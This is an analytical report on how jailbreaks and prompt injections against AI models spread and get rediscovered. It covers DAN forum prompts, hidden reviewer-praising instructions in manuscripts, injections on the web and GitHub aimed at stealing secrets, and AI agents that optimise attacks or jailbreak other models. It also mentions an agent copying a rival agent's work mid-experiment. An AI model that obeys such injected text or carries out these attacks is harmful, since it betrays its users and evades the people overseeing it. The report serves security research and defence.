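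Neither iAfrica nor Fakti.bg reports whether Gray Swan's attacks were already public. Gray Swan may have reused some prompt injections it had collected through an earlier open competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), but attacks submitted to an open competition can still be secret from everyone else. The tracker therefore shows that some models are much easier to hijack than others, but not how far public knowledge of the attacks mattered.

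Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, found that attacks developed against the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. An attacker who beats a well-defended model can therefore often reuse the attack on weaker ones. If that model's developer then fixes the flaw and the details become public, the attack is still useful against other models.

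### Why developers leave known attacks open

Publicly known attacks keep working partly because defences are expensive. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, including safety classifiers. Each layer also takes computing power whenever someone uses the model. Letting a model reason before it answers is another defence that takes money and time. In a Cisco study of 15 models, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. A company that sells a fast, cheap model therefore has a reason to leave reasoning off. Similarly, DJ Sampath, a Cisco executive, said R1 may have been cheap to build partly because DeepSeek invested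 too little in safety.

Another reason is that stronger defences often make models refuse more harmless requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did after it was trained against the past-tense attack. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025), a benchmark of more than 1,000 attack prompts, pairs each attack with a similar harmless request to measure this. FAR.AI's leaderboard used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first. Anthropic's service blocked every harmful request before Fable 5 generated anything, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many legitimate chemists it would also have blocked.

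Developers also decide which harms to defend against first. Google's service blocked nearly all of the biology requests before they reached Gemini, but none of those about nuclear weapons and radiation, explosives or cyberattacks. SpaceXAI's service blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and no more than about 8% in the other three areas. None of these requests used a jailbreak, and Gemini itself refused almost all of them. But where the service didn't block requests before they reached the model, an attack only had to get past the model's own training and any later checks.

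Efforts to avoid false refusals could explain part of this pattern. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with ordinary industrial ones. But they readily agreed that the nuclear requests were clear misuse, and Google's service still blocked none of them. It seems more likely that both companies built their strongest screening for biology and had not extended it very far into other fields.

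Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute support the same conclusion. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took hours to find, while those for other harmful content took minutes. Davies also found that models' general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, and concludes that robustness comes from engineering work aimed at it, not automatically as models improve.

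What developers measure probably affects what they fix. According to Cisco, several widely used safety benchmarks test only single messages, although adopting a persona, rephrasing after a refusal and splitting a task across a conversation are long-known methods of attack. In its tests of GPT-5.4, single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time and attacks over several messages succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.3%. A developer that looked only at the single-message results could think it had dealt with most known jailbreaks.

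Outsiders can't see how much each company spent on safeguards or what it chose not to do, so these explanations all rest on comparing results. Still, the comparisons make it hard to argue that the attacks FAR.AI used were technically impossible to stop. Known prompt injection attacks may also persist because no developer has a complete fix.

### Open-weight models and the people who run them

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a classifier or replace the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, loses that control. People who downloaded an old version can keep using it after the developer releases a safer one, and whoever runs the model can leave out any separate safety classifier. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

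This doesn't fully explain the DeepSeek case, because V4-Pro was a new model and DeepSeek could have trained it to resist the old jailbreak before release. Vulnerabilities in closed models don't always get fixed either. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples, and by the end of 2023 researchers had shown that this could remove GPT-4's safeguards. More than a year later, *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still vulnerable, even though these companies restricted the data customers could use.

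Whoever deploys a downloaded model has to add defences to it, and may not know that they are needed. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's cofounder, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". Gray Swan's figures suggest that some popular open-weight models do not meet that expectation for prompt injection.

The effect of operators' ignorance is harder to judge than the developers' part in the problem. David C found that even experienced web developers misunderstand prompt injection, which suggests that such ignorance is common. But the operator of an exposed system may have known about the risk and accepted it, or had no defence that worked well enough.

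Even operators who look into the risk can struggle to compare products. VentureBeat listed what four companies had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, including web browsing and coding. OpenAI reported testing GPT-5.5 in only one setting, connections to outside services, using known attacks. Google had published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks. A business choosing an assistant to read its email could not tell from this information which product was safest, or whether an attack that had been public for a year would still work on any of the products.

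## How attack techniques pass from a few people to many

An attack technique usually becomes easier to use as it spreads. The person who discovers it starts with an idea and may try many prompts before one works. Friends or colleagues who hear about it still have to understand the idea well enough to adapt it. Once someone posts a finished prompt on a forum, readers can paste it and add their own request. If a programmer then builds the technique into software, people can use it without understanding how it works.

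| Step | What the next person receives | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finder to small group | An idea and some rough prompts | Adapt the idea and test the results |
| Small group to forum or paper | A finished prompt or a written method | Paste the prompt, or follow the method |
| Forum or paper to tool | Software that applies the technique | Install and run it |
| Tool to routine use | A button or a default setting | Very little, perhaps not even know it is there |

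Many techniques never get that far, and some skip steps. For example, the researchers who found the past-tense jailbreak published it themselves. A technique can also appear in two places because two people found it independently.

### Jailbreak prompts in 2023

*Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), gives the fullest record of the early steps. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord chat servers, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based mostly on users' labels.

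Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 continued posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities", although the clusters contain texts, not people. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary the prompts that work and drop the rest. That is plausible, but larger clusters would tend to last longer anyway, because each extra prompt can lengthen the time between the first and the last but not shorten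 it.

The earliest large cluster grew from "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which asks ChatGPT to play a character that has no rules. It appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023 and spread to other forums or Discord about a month later. Shen and colleagues found no new versions after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against it. Prompts typically reached websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. But from September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks, and two of the large clusters appeared only on a site called FlowGPT.

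Another cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. This is only one cluster, but it suggests that even a loose group of strangers can keep a prompt from spreading widely for months.

The study also found five prompts that succeeded on at least 95% of test questions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one of which had been online for more than 240 days. The main tests used versions of the models from March 2023, so they don't show whether that prompt still worked after 240 days. On the version of ChatGPT released that November, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. By then, people who copied a prompt would often have had to reword it to make it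 work.

Newer forum data are less informative about how prompts spread. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. It found that attacks often failed to carry over from one model to another, and that psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks. But it analysed the attacks as a single snapshot, so it does not show how long a prompt lasted or how quickly it moved between sites.

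*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in real conversations were hardly more complex than ordinary prompts. Across 36 comparisons, only three differences were large enough to count even as small. This is consistent with jailbreaking taking little expertise, but the study measured the text and not the effort behind it. Someone may spend a long time finding a simple prompt or paste a long, elaborate one in seconds.

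### From prompts to tools

JailbreakChat, a website that ran in 2023, let users vote on which prompts worked. The simulation in *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that novices pick prompts with many votes and that experienced users follow whatever is currently rising. Nobody observed those choices directly, but a ranked list would clearly save a newcomer a lot of testing. AIPRM, a browser extension with about a million users, put ready-made prompts inside ChatGPT, but only 25 of the 3,930 AIPRM prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection were jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues also saw users on websites begin to release a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so visitors didn't have to handle the prompt at all.

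Researchers have also automated the writing of jailbreak prompts. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks, and the researchers used what they learned to build a prototype that generates them.

The packaging of attacks into easy-to-use tools has gone furthest for open-weight models. A method called Heretic removes a model's trained refusals with very little effort from the user, according to The New York Times's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told the newspaper that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone". Someone with no idea how refusal training works can now undo it, and that point does not depend on the word of Schwartz, who sells protection against such threats. The method requires a copy of the model, so it can't be used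 on Claude or ChatGPT through their websites.

An attack tool that adapts its text can supply some of the skill its user lacks, while one that repeats a fixed text has the same weakness as a pasted prompt. *BrowseSafe++* describes a program that takes a prompt injection from a real website and tries it on an AI agent that browses the web. If the attempt fails, the program rewrites the injection based on what the agent did and tries again. The original injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, but the rewritten ones succeeded on an average of 79%, and up to 95% for the most vulnerable agent. The tests took place in a sandbox that let the program retry from the same starting point and see exactly how each attempt had failed. An outside attacker would usually get less feedback.

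### Hidden instructions in academic manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden messages to AI systems in papers on arXiv, a public archive where scientists post manuscripts. Journals and conferences ask other scientists to review a manuscript before accepting it, and some reviewers now use a chatbot to help. The hidden messages were instructions for the chatbot to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. They were in white text or tiny fonts, so a human reader would not notice them.

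Hiding text for an AI to read dates back to at least March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that such text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants then hid instructions in their CVs to fool automated screening. Teachers hid odd requests in assignments, such as "mention a banana," to catch students who had a chatbot write their essays.

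Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more cases on 7 July and found 18 papers, one more than the initial report. In seven of them, including the oldest, from December 2022, the copy with the hidden message is a later revision, so it is hard to say which paper had one first. In the other 11, the message was already in the first version posted. Two of those date from January 2025 and nine from May and June, so the trick was in use for at least five months before the press noticed. The cluster in May and June could mean that the trick was spreading, or that researchers had already removed the messages from older papers.

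The wording strongly suggests copying. Seven papers used an identical command. Three shared a much longer message, which listed the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. Two others joined two messages that appeared separately, word for word, elsewhere in the set. Lin concludes that authors probably passed the texts around. The search exaggerates the similarity somewhat, since it looked for phrases like those in the known cases and would have missed messages worded differently. That can't explain why three papers list the same strengths and weaknesses in the same order, though some of the papers may come from the same research group.

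Anyone who could change a font colour could copy a message without knowing how prompt injection works, but they had no assurance that the message would work. Lin cites experiments in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test, the hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Lin reports no case in which hidden text changed the decision on a paper.

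After the publicity, one author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the hidden instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds that hard to believe, because a neutral instruction would work just as well as a trap, yet these messages all benefited the author. The publisher Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Lin recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page, which would expose white lettering. Lin also suggests that journals could plant harmless hidden instructions to catch reviewers who use AI without permission.

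It is unclear how far the trick spread afterwards. Lin found no examples on four other preprint archives or in published papers, but authors can include a message in a confidential submission and delete it before posting the paper. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found 502 hidden or visible instructions to give positive reviews, across 85 websites or servers, in web data mostly from October 2025. Some of these could be on product pages or in copies of the original papers, so they are not good evidence that the news inspired imitators.

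### Prompt injection on the live web

Khodayari and colleagues scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand or in groups. They found injections on about one page in 124,000. Google ran a similar search over several monthly editions of the same archive. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report bugs and propose changes, for text that AI agents would see but people would not. Many projects there use agents that read bug reports.

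| Study | What it scanned | What it found | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, October 2025 | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages | 66% of the pages with a year-old archived copy already had one then |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | No total published | Malicious category up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub reports, proposed changes and comments, August 2025 to September 2026 | 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI, of which 43 were attacks | All hidden texts up from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items between June and September 2026; no clear trend in attacks |

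Very few of these injections were meant to do serious harm. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought their total to 15,387. Of those, 13 were meant to steal information and 157 to make an AI system run a command, such as one that deletes a database. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly with requests for nonsense such as random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal data or copyrighted text, or to expose bots.

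Google found mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and messages asking AI systems to stay away. It saw few attempts to steal data. Security researchers had published data-theft prompts in 2025, but as of February 2026, attackers did not seem to be using them at scale on the open web. One elaborate promotional injection did look like the output of an automated marketing tool, so techniques may be built into tools sooner where there is easy money to make.

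People clearly copy injections. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95% of cases, although a search for known phrases is bound to favour familiar wording. One template appeared on 1,018 servers, almost always on a single page of each. A shared default setting or a single operator seems more likely than a thousand separate decisions. In about a quarter of the examples in *BrowseSafe++*, the injection and the page had no language in common, which is another hint of copying. Most often, the injection was in English and the page was in another language.

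More effort went into the GitHub attacks. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal passwords, access keys or similar secrets, 16 tried to get an agent to do an unauthorised job, and eight tried to fake its verdict on a report. Nine named the target's own tools or output fields, which means the attackers had read how the project set up its agent. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models, four followed none and the fifth, a small, fast model, followed eight. Thirty-four of the attacks were still online in November 2026, where anyone could read and copy them. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use, so some of the attackers may have been researchers testing for flaws to report.

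CVs are the exception to these low rates. A study that Nakibly and Babo cite found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs. Job applicants have an obvious reason to try, can copy the trick from anyone, and may think they have little to lose.

### Why sightings can rise faster than attacks

A rise in reported prompt injections could mean that there are more attacks, more people looking for them, or better ways of finding them. For example, the number of known cases in the manuscripts went from none to 18 within days in July 2025, but the papers had already been online for weeks or months.

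More discussion of attacks can also inflate the count. When Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for suspicious phrases, 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. When the researchers reviewed by hand 1,019 items that a language model had labelled as attacks, only 32 were real. A less careful study could have reported over a thousand attacks, and a later study with a better classifier could have reported a sharp fall even if the number of real attacks had not changed.

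Google reduced this problem by repeating its scan on different editions of the same archive. But it did not publish the number of malicious cases, so an increase of 32% could be anywhere from a few dozen more cases to several thousand. The mix of pages also varies between editions. *BrowseSafe++* reports 58,036 pages with injections that a real browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. These came from about 1.09 million pages that filters had already marked as suspicious or that contained suspicious phrases, so the figure doesn't measure how common injections are among all the pages the agent read.

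The GitHub trend is more reliable because Nakibly and Babo collected every new public report and proposed change for four months, using the same method throughout. The rate of hidden text for AI more than doubled, but most of the growth came from projects leaving notes for their own agents. The monthly numbers of attacks were 15, 5, 8 and 4. Eleven of the first 15 came from one account on one day, and without them the monthly number is roughly flat. With so few attacks, a moderate rise or fall would be hard to detect.

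Khodayari and colleagues also checked older copies of the pages and found that most pages with an archived copy had carried their injections for at least a year, so a first sighting is not necessarily a first use. These copies can't show whether the total grew, because the count excludes pages that removed an injection before October 2025.

### Criminal and militant groups

The evidence that criminals share jailbreaks is suggestive but thin. Shen and colleagues cite research reporting that jailbreak prompts increasingly appear in underground services that misuse public models. Their own data show people keeping prompts off public sites, but these people are not necessarily criminals, since some only want to stop the developer from fixing a trick they enjoy using. The New York Times reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in an attempt to break into about 30 companies and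 government agencies. This is evidence of serious misuse, but it does not show that the hackers got a jailbreak from anyone else.

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same prompt injection templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unconnected people copying each other would leave much the same pattern, and neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

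None of these studies identifies a militant group that shares jailbreaks. They would probably have missed one, since they mostly covered public websites and Discord servers that anyone could find through a directory. The counts above would not include a group that passed a working jailbreak among a few trusted members.

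## How soon someone else finds the same attack

A group that shares a jailbreak among a few trusted members can lose its exclusive use of it even if nobody talks, because outsiders may find the same weakness in the model. This happens with ordinary software too. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, which much of the web relied on. The flaw went unnoticed for about three years. In 2014, a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it separately within a few days of each other.

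Leaks may be a less common way for a secret to end. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND Corporation, drew on interviews with people who find software flaws for a living. They said their attacks mostly stopped working because developers had rewritten the code, and less often because someone else had found the flaw. None of them blamed a leak or a customer's careless use of the attack, although they rarely knew what their customers did with it. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot could stop a jailbreak from working even if the chatbot's developer had never heard of the jailbreak.

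For AI systems, "the same attack" has to mean the same technique, since two people will hardly ever write the same long prompt word for word. A broader definition of a technique makes rediscovery seem faster. Many people have thought of hiding a harmful request in a story, but far fewer will have found a particular way of doing it that works on a well-defended model.

### A simple model of rediscovery

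Suppose several people are searching independently for attacks on a system, and each has a small, constant chance of finding a particular attack on any day. Let h be their combined rate of finding it, in finds per year. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is then exp(−ht).

This follows from dividing the t years into n short steps. The chance of a find in each step is about ht/n, so the chance of no find in all n steps is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ht) as the steps get shorter. The half-life, the time after which there is an even chance that someone else has found the attack, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69/h. If h is 0.1, the half-life is about seven years.

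In this model, doubling the amount of searching halves a secret's half-life. The half-life doesn't depend on the secret's age, so a secret that has lasted five years is as likely to last another year as one found yesterday.

The rate depends on how many people are searching, which can be very different from the number of users. ChatGPT's many users apparently never noticed the word-repetition attack, and as far as is known, Go players used KataGo for years without exploiting its weakness to the cyclic attack. People who are not searching can still raise h a little, as when safety researchers find a jailbreak by accident.

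### How long software flaws stay secret

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group, which they call BUSBY, that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock.

If the chance that someone else finds the attack within one year is 5.76%, then exp(−h) is 0.9424, where h is the yearly rate of discovery. That makes h about 0.059 and the half-life, the time by which the chance of discovery reaches 50%, 11.7 years. Ten times as much searching would raise h to 0.59 and cut the half-life to 14 months.

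| Search effort | h, finds per year | Found within 90 days | Found within a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in RAND's yearly figure | 0.059 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 11.7 years |
| Ten times as much | 0.59 | 14% | 45% | 14 months |
| A hundred times as much | 5.9 | 77% | 99.7% | 6 weeks |

The chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year rises from 5.8% to 45%, rather than tenfold to 58%, because some of the extra finds would duplicate another searcher's.

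RAND's other results show how rough these numbers are. The 5.76% is a median, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so the rate probably varied a lot from year to year. Over 90 days, the rate was 0.87%, lower than the model's 1.5%. Ablon and Bogart also estimated lifetimes directly for 127 exploits whose dates they knew. These lasted an average of 6.9 years before someone else disclosed the flaw, and half were disclosed within 5.07 years. An average of 6.9 years implies an h of about 0.145, more than twice the rate in the table. The lifetime estimate leaves out flaws in products that nobody maintains any more, which probably explains part of the difference. Depending on the measure, the half-life for this one group could be from about five to about twelve years.

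People in the trade disagree even more widely. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, of the zero-day supplier Exodus, put the average shelf life nearer to one year, with a range from a month to three years.

### Why another study found more rediscovery

Herr and colleagues used public and company records to count how often two parties reported the same flaw to a developer. Of the 2,679 flaws they studied, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had more than one finder.

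| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The studies' results probably differ mainly because they looked at different kinds of flaws. BUSBY needed flaws that would stay secret and that attackers could use, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups like it search in different places from people who report flaws publicly. They also say that automated testing, which feeds a program junk input until it crashes, tends to find different flaws from those that experts find by reading code. Herr and colleagues counted Google's automated testing system as a separate finder, so a flaw reported by both the system and an outsider counted as a rediscovery. Flaws that are easy to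 find by automated testing will have more finders.

Both studies also miss some discoveries. Developers have little reason to record a second report, and people have little reason to send one once a fix is public. OpenSSL's own records credit only one of the two finders of Heartbleed, so the best-known case of rediscovery doesn't appear as one in the data. Neither study includes discoveries by criminals and governments that keep a flaw secret. According to The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, made this objection to RAND's figures. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the error could instead be an overestimate, since public disclosure is only a stand-in for discovery by an adversary and may happen more often.

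Herr and colleagues' higher rates are probably the better guide for a flaw that anyone could find with common tools, while RAND's lower rates fit one that took specialists a lot of work to find. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. The Intercept reported that in their study, neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely used programs became known sooner than others. But the study covered so few exploits that it could easily have missed a real pattern.

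### When searchers are not independent and the rate is not constant

The model assumes that people search independently and that h stays constant. Neither assumption holds very well for software. A quarter of RAND's 127 exploits were gone after 1.51 years, a rate of about 0.19 a year. The rate was only about 0.11 from then until half were gone.

Some flaws are easier to find than others, which could produce this pattern even if the rate for each flaw never changed. Suppose that half of a group's secrets are easy to find, with an h of 1, and half are hard, with an h of 0.05. Other people will find about a third of the secrets in the first year. By the start of the third year, they will have found most of the easy ones, and during that year they will find only about one in eight of those that remain. A secret that has lasted two years is therefore more likely than a new one to last another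 year, although the simple model treats them the same.

Herr and colleagues found a steeper drop in the rate of rediscovery. Other people reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws again within a month and 10.2% within a year, whereas a constant rate would have led to about 58% within a year. However, reports of a flaw mostly stop once the developer publishes a fix, so it is hard to say how much the rate would have dropped without fixes.

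The two discoveries of Heartbleed are difficult to explain by independent searching at a constant rate. At a rate of about one find every three years, the chance of a second within a week of the first would be around 0.6%. It could have been a coincidence, but something may also have led both teams to look at the same code. Security researchers follow one another's work, and a series of flaws in one product suggests that there are probably more. Herr and colleagues say that when two reports come very close together, the finders may have known about each other's efforts.

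Shared ideas can also make extra searchers less useful. If ten teams run the same tool in the same way, they will mostly find the same flaws, and h will hardly change for flaws that the tool can't detect. The tenfold example in the table holds only if the new searchers are as varied as the old ones.

### How long experts take to jailbreak a model

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people independently find the same jailbreak. The closest figures are for how long experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak. Davies gave these figures without naming the models.

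| Model and type of request | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| One model | About 10 minutes |
| A model released six months later | Over 7 hours |
| A single model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes to 5 hours |

Davies gave the talk soon after GPT-5 was released, so these models are now old. In 2026 the institute's experts needed six hours for GPT-5.5, which suggests that well-defended models were still taking them hours rather than weeks, although the tests may not have been directly comparable.

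The ten minutes and the seven hours measure different things. The team broke into the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes was mostly the time needed to try it. That attack presumably no longer worked on the later model, so the team had to search for another.

More importantly, the team was looking for any jailbreak that worked, not one that someone else had already found. Suppose a model has 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and a team finds one every seven hours. Each find could be any of the 100, so the team would need an average of 700 hours to find a particular one, or more than four months of full-time work. Ten such teams working at the same time would need an average of less than two weeks. If there were only five jailbreaks, a single team would need an average of 35 hours. Nobody knows the real number, so h can't be calculated from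 the institute's times. The search costs in FAR.AI's leaderboard have the same limitation.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak doesn't care whether it is the one somebody else is keeping secret. If a model has many, keeping one secret or fixing it does little to stop other people from breaking in. Ablon and Bogart make the same point about software, where finding and fixing one flaw gives users only modest protection if there is usually another.

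Davies also said that attackers became more sophisticated each time defences improved, and that the team had still broken every model it tested. The rediscovery rate for a given attack could therefore rise as searchers get better, or fall as new defences make the attack harder to find.

### AI agents that improve attack methods

Automated searchers could increase h much faster than human ones, because anyone who can pay for the computing power can run more of them. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the research. The agents worked on attacks that add a short string of tokens to a prompt to make a model produce a chosen reply. An attacker needs the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to the string will make that reply more likely, and outsiders can get those numbers only for open-weight models.

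The agents wrote the programs that search for the strings, rather than the strings themselves. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published methods, their past results and a scoring script with a fixed computing budget, then told it to keep proposing better methods. It read the earlier results, wrote a new version, tested it and used the result to decide what to try next.

On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety classifier from OpenAI, the agent's best method succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests that it had not used in development, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. In separate experiments, the agent practised by making three small models, unrelated to the final target, print random tokens. The researchers then used the resulting method for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The method succeeded on all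 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published method after automated tuning. The attack only had to make the model print one harmless word, so a more complicated goal might have been harder.

The researchers also cut the agents' library down to a single method, GCG, which many of the others build on. They compared methods by "loss", which measures how far a model is from giving the chosen reply, so lower is better.

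| Agent | Best loss with all 33 methods | Best loss with GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Both agents did much worse. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and downloaded a small model it required. Opus 4.6's result was still better than that of the strongest published method without extra tuning (3.78), but worse than that of the same method after tuning (1.70). The experiment shows that having the methods collected in one place, ready to run, helped the agents a great deal. Because they kept their internet access, it does not show what they could have done if the other methods had never been published.

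Most of the agents' progress came from combining known methods and adjusting their settings. The researchers saw few new ideas, and those were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. They think a setup that allowed smaller experiments might produce more new ideas.

*Claudini* also gives some evidence on whether separate searches find the same method. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, separately settled on the same basic idea, though their discoveries were not fully independent because both started from the same library. But when Opus 4.6 attacked the OpenAI classifier twice, with no access to its earlier work the second time, it produced two very different methods. In another run, an agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was working on the same computers, looked at its solutions and began to copy them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier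 point.

### AI agents that carry out known attacks

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested a simpler form of automation that does not need access to a model's internals. Four reasoning models tried to talk nine target models into giving harmful help. For each conversation, an attacker received instructions and one of 70 harmful goals, which included cybercrime, weapons and poisons. It then held a ten-turn conversation without further human help. Three models scored the answers for harm from 0 to 5, and two of these were also in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was a target.

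The paper's overall success rate of 97.14% counts a goal as reached if at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score, which happened for 68 of the 70 goals. If every pairing had the same independent chance of success, about 9% each would be enough to give that result. The rates for individual targets, which count a goal as reached if any of the four attackers succeeded, ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61.43%. When the researchers simply asked for the harmful information, no target gave a top-scoring answer more than about 4% of the time, so the conversations made a large difference for most models.

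The attackers varied just as much. DeepSeek-R1 reached the highest score on 90% of the goals with at least one target, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often disclosed its plan to the target, or stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

These agents mostly used persuasion strategies that their instructions had named, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose. Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that. This is good evidence that someone with no skill at writing jailbreaks could have an agent carry out known techniques, but much weaker evidence that agents would rediscover a secret one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may be more inventive.

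### What rediscovery means for publishing an attack

Publishing an attack ends its secrecy and can also make related attacks easier to find, because other people and their agents can combine it with what they already have. The experiment with the reduced library suggests that this second effect could be large, at least for attacks that need a model's internals. Working code is likely to help an agent more than a general description, since the agent can run the code and build on it.

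*Claudini* defends publication by arguing that the weaknesses exist anyway, and that silence helps only the attackers who would find them regardless. The strength of this argument depends on h. At RAND's yearly rate, a secret attack has a 94% chance of not being found by anyone else within a year, so secrecy would probably keep it from attackers for that long. With a hundred times as much searching, someone else would almost certainly find it within the year. Secrecy would then delay attackers by a few weeks, while people who could build defences would know nothing about the attack.

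Other people will probably soon find an attack that combines published techniques, since AI agents can already make such combinations quickly. They will probably take longer to find one that began with an odd observation, such as the effect of word repetition on ChatGPT. The finder can't rely on waiting to see whether anyone else reports the attack, because others who find it may keep it secret too.

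One could roughly estimate how soon someone else will find an attack by giving several AI agents the published literature, but not the secret, and timing how long they take to find the same attack. The agents would need to be different models and work separately. Otherwise, their results could agree because they share a model or saw each other's work. Even if all of them failed, someone might still find the attack with other agents or more computing power.

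## What changes once the developer learns of an attack

A developer may learn of an attack from the person who found it, from records of how people use the model, or from a post on a forum. The attack keeps working until a fix reaches users, and a hasty fix may block only the specific prompt that was reported.

### From report to repair

The developer first has to reproduce the attack. Someone runs the reported prompt, usually several times because the output can vary, and checks whether the answers would help with something harmful. They also try the prompt with other harmful requests, to see whether it is a universal jailbreak, and on the company's other models, to see which of them need the repair.

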